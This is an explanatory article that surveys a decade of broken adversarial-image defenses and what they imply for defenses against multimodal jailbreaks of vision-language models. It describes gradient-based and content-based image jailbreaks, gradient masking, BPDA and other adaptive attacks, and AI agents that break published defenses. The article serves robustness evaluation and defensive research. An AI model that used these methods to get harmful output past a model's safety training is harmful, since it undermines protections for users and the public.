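# What a decade of broken image defenses teaches about multimodal jailbreak defenses

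## What are adversarial images and image jailbreaks?

An adversarial image is an image that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a machine-learning model gives an output its developers did not intend. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A change too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier replace a correct label with a wrong one. From about 2014, researchers published many defenses against such images. Attackers who knew how the defenses worked re-examined some of them and broke most of the ones they tested. The problem has since spread to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and write text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A multimodal jailbreak is an image, usually with some text, that gets a harmful answer from the model anyway. Researchers now propose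 defenses against these jailbreaks too, and the record of the older image defenses bears on how far to trust the new ones.

### Adversarial images for a classifier

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the standard definition. Take an image $x$ with true label $y$ and add a change $\delta$. The result, $x + \delta$, is adversarial if it lies close to $x$ and the classifier gives it a label other than $y$. The most common measure of closeness is the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians write as the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

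$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A digital image usually stores the brightness of each pixel, in each of three colors, as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as the typical limit in the early work. With that budget, each value can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. All the values may change at once, each in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

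The budget is meant to keep the change small enough that the picture still shows the same thing, so the right label is still $y$ and any other label is a mistake. A large budget doesn't ensure this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier could label correctly.

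### Following the gradient

Random changes within the budget rarely fool a classifier, and attackers do much better by using a gradient. A classifier has many internal numbers, called weights and written $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is low when the classifier confidently gives image $x$ the label $y$ and high when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly. The attacker uses it to adjust the image so that the loss rises, keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images.

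The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of full size:

$$x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

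$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget permits, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For the earlier pixel value of 100, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2, PGD starts from a random point in the permitted range, say 105. While the gradient is positive, the value goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient is negative there, the next step takes the value to 106. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label runs the same loop but lowers the loss for that label.

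Even FGSM's single step can make an ordinary network misclassify most images. Mądry and colleagues trained a small classifier to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. FGSM cut that to 6.4% when allowed a large change to each pixel, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then wrote the defender's task as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

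The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, and attacked it in several ways, each with a budget of 8/255. The network's robust accuracy, the share of images it still labeled correctly under attack, depended heavily on which attack they used.

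| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the weakest of these attacks would have concluded that the network was almost immune. Its true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces an error. Every measured figure is an upper limit on that share, because a better attack may find errors that earlier ones missed.

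### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A figure for robust accuracy therefore needs a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to make the model output any wrong label or one specific label. The capabilities include the budget.

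Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and often computes an attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will transfer to the target, as in the table's rows for copies. A gray-box attacker knows some of the model's components. This case matters for VLMs because developers often build them around image-processing networks that anyone can download. Carlini and colleagues hold that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which the design is public and only a small, replaceable key stays secret.

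An attacker may or may not use that knowledge. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defense under test. A static attack set is a fixed collection of inputs, made before the defense existed or without regard to it. A tester who has all of a model's weights can still run an old attack with its default settings, and an attacker who can only query the model can adapt by trial and error.

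*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why static attacks strongly favor the defender. Any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from some fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train a model to resist them or a detector to spot them. An attack that depends on the defended model's weights has no fixed distribution to learn. Static attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as gradient masking, where a defense makes the gradients useless but adversarial images still exist.

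### How a vision-language model handles an image

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most open VLMs of the time shared. A vision encoder, usually a ready-made network such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns the image into a list of numbers. A projection layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then receives the converted image alongside the user's text and writes a reply. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023, a 224-by-224-pixel image takes up as much space as 32 tokens, or word pieces.

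A multimodal model's refusals come from its language model, which developers train on examples of instructions with good responses and reward for responses that human raters prefer. MiniGPT-4 was built by attaching vision parts to a frozen language model that already had this training, so its refusal training covered only text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), still finds that safety training is commonly strongest for text.

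Images are also easier for an attacker to optimize than text. A search over text has to replace one word with another, while pixel values are close to continuous and can be changed by small amounts. In a white-box setting, the attacker can use gradients to calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen reply more likely. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compared a text attack and an image attack with the same objective on MiniGPT-4. The text attack took about twelve times the computation and was less effective.

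### Two kinds of image jailbreak

In a pixel-optimized jailbreak, the attacker runs PGD on the VLM much as they would on a classifier, but to raise the probability of unwanted text instead of a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues used this attack in 2023 to elicit profane or abusive output from three open VLMs, and succeeded on every attempt.

Qi and colleagues tested adversarial images at several budgets. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 complied with 26.2% of requests for attacks on social groups. An adversarial image raised this to 61.5% at a budget of 16/255, 77.7% at 64/255, and 78.5% with no limit. These figures are dated, since they come from small models from 2023. Still, an attacker limited to 16/255 got most of the increase that an unlimited attacker did.

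Such figures are attack success rates (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. The equivalent rate for a classifier is easy to compute because a label is either right or wrong. For a VLM, a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and the judge may be a keyword rule, another model or a person. Keyword rules make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues found a reply that their rule counted as a success even though the model had sworn and then immediately said it was joking. An ASR is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful replies to 50.1% of requests about violence and crime with no attack, so the 80.0% under the smallest budget was a rise of about 30 points.

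A content-based jailbreak works through what the picture shows. In their survey, Jain and colleagues describe attacks in which the image contains an instruction as readable text, and others in which a realistic scene supplies the harmful context while the written request looks harmless by itself. Anyone with black-box access can try these attacks, because they need no gradients. The survey's formula for a jailbreak keeps the older requirement that $\delta$ stay within a budget, which fits these attacks poorly because an image made from scratch to display a sentence has no original $x$ to stay close to.

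Rando and colleagues explain why image jailbreaks don't need a perturbation budget, a limit on how much an attacker may change an image. For a classifier, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so it isn't an attack, and researchers needed a budget to keep the content fixed. A VLM should never write certain things whatever image it receives, so an attacker may try any image. A user trying to jailbreak a model also doesn't need to hide the attack. The budget matters again when an outsider plants an image that an innocent user will later pass to the model, because the attacker then has a reason to hide the changes.

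Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint about classifiers in 2018. They argued that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. Their example was a pirated boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate obvious cropping if it gets the stream past the copyright filter. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues conceded that limiting attackers to small changes matches real threats poorly, but defended it as a minimum test, because a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. The inference is even stronger for VLMs, since an attacker with no limits can submit the same image that worked at 8/255.

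The type of jailbreak determines how much of the older work transfers. For pixel-optimized jailbreaks, the attack methods carry over directly. PGD works much as before, and testers can look for gradient masking in the same way. The main older defenses, adversarial training and certificates (proofs that no change within a stated budget alters a model's decision), carry over less easily. Qi and colleagues judged in 2023 that both require too much computation for models of this size, and that most such defenses rely on a fixed list of labels, whereas a VLM writes free text. They added that the small budgets behind these defenses no longer apply, since a jailbreak image need not look unaltered. For content-based jailbreaks, tools that depend on $\varepsilon$ are less useful. A certificate for every image within 8/255 of a holiday photograph does not cover a picture of a typed sentence. Gradients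 also help less, because choosing the words to display is again a search over text. The older testing procedure still applies, which is to state the threat model, assume the attacker knows the defense, and test with attacks built to beat it. A defense that passes a strong PGD test may still fail against readable text, and vice versa.

### One success refutes, no failure proves

Attackers and defenders have unequal burdens of proof, both for classifiers and for the two kinds of jailbreak. Athalye and colleagues note that one way around a defense is enough to show that it can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. To refute a claim about a defense, an attack must stay within the terms of that claim. If the claim is safety at 8/255, a successful attack at 32/255 may reveal a lot about how useful the defense is, but it does not refute the claim. If the claim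 is a rate, such as an ASR below 5%, refuting it takes a method that reliably exceeds that rate, and a single harmful reply is not enough.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure, because a lack of incidents may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. He reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. Security can be proved, but only under assumptions about what an attacker can do. A certificate with a pixel budget is a proof of this kind, since it assumes that the attacker stays within the budget.

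Testing every permitted image is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and under a perturbation limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted images for a single photograph. Random testing covers almost none of them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

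Mądry and colleagues made the most serious attempt to draw a broader conclusion from failed attacks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The argument is reasonable, and they allowed that isolated images with much higher loss might still exist.

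Test results can understate the danger even when the attack is competent. In the hand-judged tests by Qi and colleagues, requests for expressions of malice toward humanity succeeded 73.3% of the time at a budget of 32/255 but only 53.3% at 64/255. Every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so an attacker with the larger budget could have done at least as well. Some of the gap may be chance, since the tests used so few instructions. The rest arose because the search missed better images that the larger budget allowed.

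Carlini and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall in their 2023 study. Two leading text attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4. This could have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, they built test problems on an older model, GPT-2, using brute force to make sure that each had a solution. The better attack solved 11.1% of them and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the attacks still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would break the models that had seemed robust, and Zou and colleagues published such an attack the same summer.

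## How many published image defenses were broken?

Outside researchers who re-tested published image defenses usually found them weaker than the designers had reported. Four studies from 2016 to 2020 tested 33 defenses in total, 32 for images and one for speech recognition. The researchers broke 31, some completely and others only partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

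*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attacked one prominent defense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) covered ten detectors. Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen from three conferences. The studies report results in different units, so the last two columns below give one example from each study.

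| Re-evaluation | Year | Examined | Broken | Example, under earlier attacks | Same example, under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | 1 | 1 | Defensive distillation: under 0.5% of attacks succeed | 96.4% succeed |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2017 | 10 | 10 | Dropout detector: catches 96% of attacks | 98% of attacks succeed |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | PixelDefend: 46% accuracy | 9% accuracy |
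| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | 13 | 13, at least partly | Error-correcting codes: 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy |

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had some of the most impressive early numbers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method uses a softmax function, which turns a network's raw class scores $Z_i$, called logits, into probabilities. The softmax includes a number $T$, the temperature:

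$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. An unclear digit might get 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. The defender then trains another network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, hoping it will fit the training data less rigidly. When the new network goes into use, the defender sets $T$ back to 1.

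That last step explains most of the apparent robustness. A network that trains at $T = 100$ learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 482 with distillation and 5.8 without it. At $T = 1$, logits this large push every probability almost exactly to 0 or 1, and small changes to the image barely change the probabilities. When the logits of two classes differ by 5, the slope of the softmax is about 0.007, but when they differ by 500 it is about $10^{-217}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$ and gave this as the reason for the defense's success. But this was gradient masking, because the adversarial images still existed.

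Carlini and Wagner slightly modified the attack that distillation had stopped, mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing gradients. The attack then produced a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing an average of about 36 pixels in each. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, but they warn that this comparison is unfair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

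The same month, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method. This is compatible with the break, because that attack relies on the gradients that distillation flattens. In August, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three stronger attacks, which succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade the original method and proposed a variant.

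### Ten detectors

Because correctly labeling adversarial images was so difficult, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They began with an attacker who did not know a detector was present, which should be the easy case for a detector. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector, which examined a network's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

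An attacker who knew the detector could evade all ten. Carlini and Wagner set no limit on how much the attacker could change an image, so they measured robustness by the size of the change needed, in Euclidean distance. By this measure, five detectors gave no improvement, three gave a slight one, and two helped only on simple data. One method trained the classifier to put adversarial images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of attacks from attackers who didn't know about it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger than those needed against an undefended network.

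Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One looked for unusual patterns using principal component analysis, which breaks data into its main directions of variation. It worked on MNIST digits because the border pixels of a normal image are nearly always black, while typical attacks left them slightly gray. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first attack they designed for it. With a different loss function, the attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but they remained invisible.

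### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues targeted every defense that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker and was accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, except for two that came with proofs. One of the nine they targeted was a technique for characterizing adversarial images. Its designers did not intend it as a defense, although they argued that attackers would find it hard to evade.

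Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues replaced those gradients with usable estimates, which let them break six of the seven completely and the other partly.

| Defense | How it works | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off values | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
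| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from their neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
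| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 55% |

Several of these defenses had looked respectable, with reported accuracies of more than 60% for the best input transformations and 50% for thermometer encoding.

The figures in the table are not directly comparable because the images and budgets differ. Defense-GAN has the highest figure, but only on handwritten digits, and Athalye and colleagues counted it as partly broken. It replaces each input with a similar image from a generative network. They found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defense would leave these images unchanged, so by that reasoning its accuracy would be 0%. The actual software searches for replacements imperfectly, which prevents this attack from working, and a different attack succeeded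 only 45% of the time.

Cascade adversarial training survived re-evaluation partly because its designers had claimed little robustness. They ran a strong attack themselves and reported 16% accuracy at about half the usual budget of 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70% accuracy at that smaller budget, so a defense can survive re-evaluation and still be weak.

### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

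In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robustness of all thirteen defenses they examined. These defenses should have been harder to break than earlier ones because, by their estimate, the share of defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They contacted every team of designers, and twelve of the thirteen confirmed the results.

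Nine of the thirteen have before-and-after figures on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255, or 0.031, unless the table gives another.

| Defense | Earlier test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% |
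| EMPIR, a vote among low-precision networks | 13.5% accuracy (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% (ε = 0.031) |
| "The Odds are Odd" | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Mixup inference | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, without and with adversarial training | 35% and 50% accuracy | 15% and 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% accuracy | 11% and 37% |

The remaining four did no better. A classifier built on generative models mislabeled every attacked CIFAR-10 image, and a detector that combined two tests caught none of the attacks that fooled its classifier. A defense based on the Fourier transform had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on digits with 55 pixels altered, but the new attack typically needed to alter about 15, the same as for an undefended network. The speech defense raised the size of the change an attacker needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

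Some of the breaks took very little ingenuity. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its designers had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack removed the remaining accuracy.

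"Broken" covers quite different outcomes. Mixup inference, which averages a network's answers over blends of the input with other images, kept 43.9% accuracy under attack. But the underlying network had its own adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defense added almost nothing. ME-Net removes random pixels and fills them in again. Its plain version kept 15%, and Tramèr and colleagues could not push its underlying network below 10%, which they considered remarkable for a network without adversarial training. The better version of asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class, kept 37%. This is real robustness, though less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

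Combining a new defense with adversarial training sometimes left a network less robust than adversarial training alone. With ME-Net, accuracy under attack was 32%, compared with more than 40% for the same kind of network without it, and k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with thermometer encoding, where the accuracy of the combination fell from a reported 80% to 30%. When a defense weakens the attacks used in training, the network learns less from them.

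### Sabre and attacks by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool could test defenses thoroughly. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many defenses AI agents could break. They collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers, the earliest being defensive distillation in 2015 and the latest dating from 2024. An agent received a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. A defense counted as broken if the agent's altered images cut accuracy to less than half the normal level.

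The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Together, all the models tested broke 14. The agents did much better on 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of those.

Most of the agents' failures had more to do with software than with the robustness of the defenses. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the form it needed, obtained gradients from 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. People had already broken some of the defenses that the agents could not. For example, no agent got an implementation of the error-correcting codes defense below 62.9% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues had pushed it below 5%.

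Sabre, one of the newest defenses in the collection, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. It filters an image's frequencies and then reconstructs the image. The Claude 3.7 agent cut one implementation's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and another's from 87.9% to 18.6%. In its extended reasoning mode, the same model reduced the first implementation's accuracy only to 98.9%. Carlini and colleagues caution against treating any success in the benchmark as a definitive break, because they may have used simplified versions of the defenses or poor settings.

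The agents' scores are also out of date, because they come from early 2025 models and agents have improved a great deal since then. Cost was already no obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

### What the tally leaves out

Nobody has counted all the published image defenses. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints, more than 600,000 papers, and found 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial images. They narrowed these to 211 clearly distinct defenses with public code, but could run the code for only 46 papers. They counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652 candidates. Most of the rest have had no comparable scrutiny. The figure of 31 out of 33 covers defenses that attackers chose to study, so it isn't a failure rate for the whole field.

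The way researchers chose which defenses to attack could bias the failure rate in either direction. Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers from three selective conferences, which should have favored better work. They also wanted each defense to illustrate a different idea, and skipped those they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported every defense they selected, whatever the result. Dozens of published defenses are minor variants of adversarial training, the one approach that held up in 2018. A census that counted each variant separately would probably find a lower failure rate, without showing that more ideas work.

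Publishing habits also affect the count. Carlini and colleagues note that academics seldom consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish when they have broken several. Some successful attacks are probably never published, and attackers who fail have even less to publish.

The older results also depend on how well the attackers rebuilt the defenses. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions. They found one detector very hard to train, so the original may have been somewhat better than their copy. This matters less for the 2020 study, because all thirteen teams shared their code.

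One of the defenses that nobody has re-examined could be effective, but the companies that run commercial VLMs do not appear to be using it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on freely available image encoders and sent the resulting images to six commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The images made the models misidentify people or overlook indecent content between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

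## Why did gradient masking fool evaluators?

Most designers of the broken defenses had tested them, often with PGD or another respected attack. When the attack found few adversarial images, they concluded that few existed. That inference fails under gradient masking because PGD can miss nearby adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses.

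Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the error with two quantities. The true adversarial risk $L(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on the worst permitted version of each test image. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so evaluators run some attack $f$ and report the loss on the images it finds, $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

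$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

An attack can overestimate a defense's robustness but not underestimate it, whereas an ordinary test score can err either way. A good score may therefore mean that the risk is low or that the defense's weaknesses are hard to find. Designers who adjust a defense until its score improves may be making its weaknesses harder to find without knowing it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares this to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the intended task, and warns that a defense may rely on masking despite its designers' best efforts.

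Uesato and colleagues looked for obscurity with stronger attacks, including one called SPSA that needs no gradients. SPSA picks a random direction $v$, in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount $\delta$, and compares the attacker's objective $J$ on either side of the current image:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Averaging over many directions gives an attack a rough slope to follow. On ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the stronger attacks cut a denoising defense's accuracy from 75% to 0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network stayed at about 47%.

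### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image consists of one pixel with brightness $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A defense rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, $z$, and a classifier then computes a score:

$$s = 10\,(0.58 - z)$$

A positive score means "cat". At $x = 0.52$ the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.8, so the label is "cat". The attacker has a budget of 0.05 and may choose any $x$ from 0.47 to 0.57. By the chain rule, the gradient is

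$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{ds}{dz}\cdot\frac{dz}{dx} = -10 \times 0 = 0$$

because a tiny change to 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. PGD starting from 0.52 never moves, and an evaluator would record the image as robust. Yet every value between 0.55 and 0.57 rounds to 0.6, which scores −0.2 and loses the "cat" label.

The rounding makes this classifier weaker. Without it, the worst permitted value, 0.57, would score +0.1 and still count as a cat. Both versions appear robust under PGD, but only the one without rounding is robust.

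SPSA can detect a slope despite the rounding if its probes are far enough apart. With $\delta = 0.05$, it compares the scores at 0.57 and 0.47 and gets a slope of $(-0.2 - 0.8)/0.1 = -10$. With $\delta = 0.01$, it compares the scores at 0.53 and 0.51, which both round to 0.5, and gets a slope of zero. So a gradient-free attack can fail for much the same reason as a gradient-based one.

### Shattered gradients

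Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" when it is missing or wrong, either because a step in the defense has no useful derivative or because of numerical problems. Rounding shatters gradients, and one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), used a version of it. Guo and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning an image before classification. One reduced each color value to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels. The others were cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, rebuilding the image from a random selection of its pixels, and "quilting" it from a library of a million small patches of clean images.

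Guo and colleagues credited the strength of their two best methods, rebuilding and quilting, to randomness and the lack of a derivative, which they said would make the methods hard to circumvent. Their best defense stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the network's weights but didn't know about the defense. They criticized some earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the defense, but this test didn't meet that assumption either.

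The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass calculates the output, and the backward pass works out how much each input contributed to it. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass and substitutes something smoother on the backward pass. Let $g$ be the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier. Cleaning should leave an image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

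$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the one-pixel example, this replaces the zero with a one, and the gradient becomes $-10 \times 1 = -10$. The attacker wants a lower score and so raises $x$. A step of 0.05 leads to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6 and flips the label within the budget. Smaller steps also work. A step of 0.02 moves the pixel to 0.54 without changing the score, but the substitute gradient is still −10, so the attacker takes another step to 0.56, which also rounds to 0.6. The substitute slope is wrong at almost every point but right on average, because the rounded value rises by 0.1 each time $x$ rises by 0.1.

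The forward pass must use the real defense. An attacker who ignored the rounding on both passes would also arrive at 0.57, but would compute a score of +0.1 and conclude the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defense on both passes was useless against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The substitute can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into ten on-off values, 1111110000, which look nothing like the original number. To attack that defense, Athalye and colleagues used a backward pass in which each value rises gradually instead of switching on. Among Guo and colleagues' defenses, the identity was enough to attack bit reduction and JPEG compression, but the two methods that also involved randomness required BPDA together with an averaging technique. The attacks produced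 a chosen wrong label every time.

Gradients can also shatter in networks with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary image classifiers trained on voting data. The models often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so the gradient vanished in floating-point arithmetic, much as it had with defensive distillation. Changing the attack's loss function restored the gradient.

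### Random gradients

Some defenses change the image or the network at random each time they run. The gradient then depends on the random draw, so a step that helps the attacker under one draw may do nothing under the next.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. Size and position together gave 12,528 possible patterns. Under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack, a network called Inception-v3 with this defense was 96.9% accurate when the attacker didn't know about the defense, 97.4% when the attacker optimized for a single fixed pattern, and 62.9% when the attacker optimized for 21 fixed patterns together.

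The last figure suggested that an attacker who covered more patterns would do better still. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns but called it "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Combined with an adversarially trained network, their defense also came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks. But the attackers had no access to the models and did not know which defense they faced.

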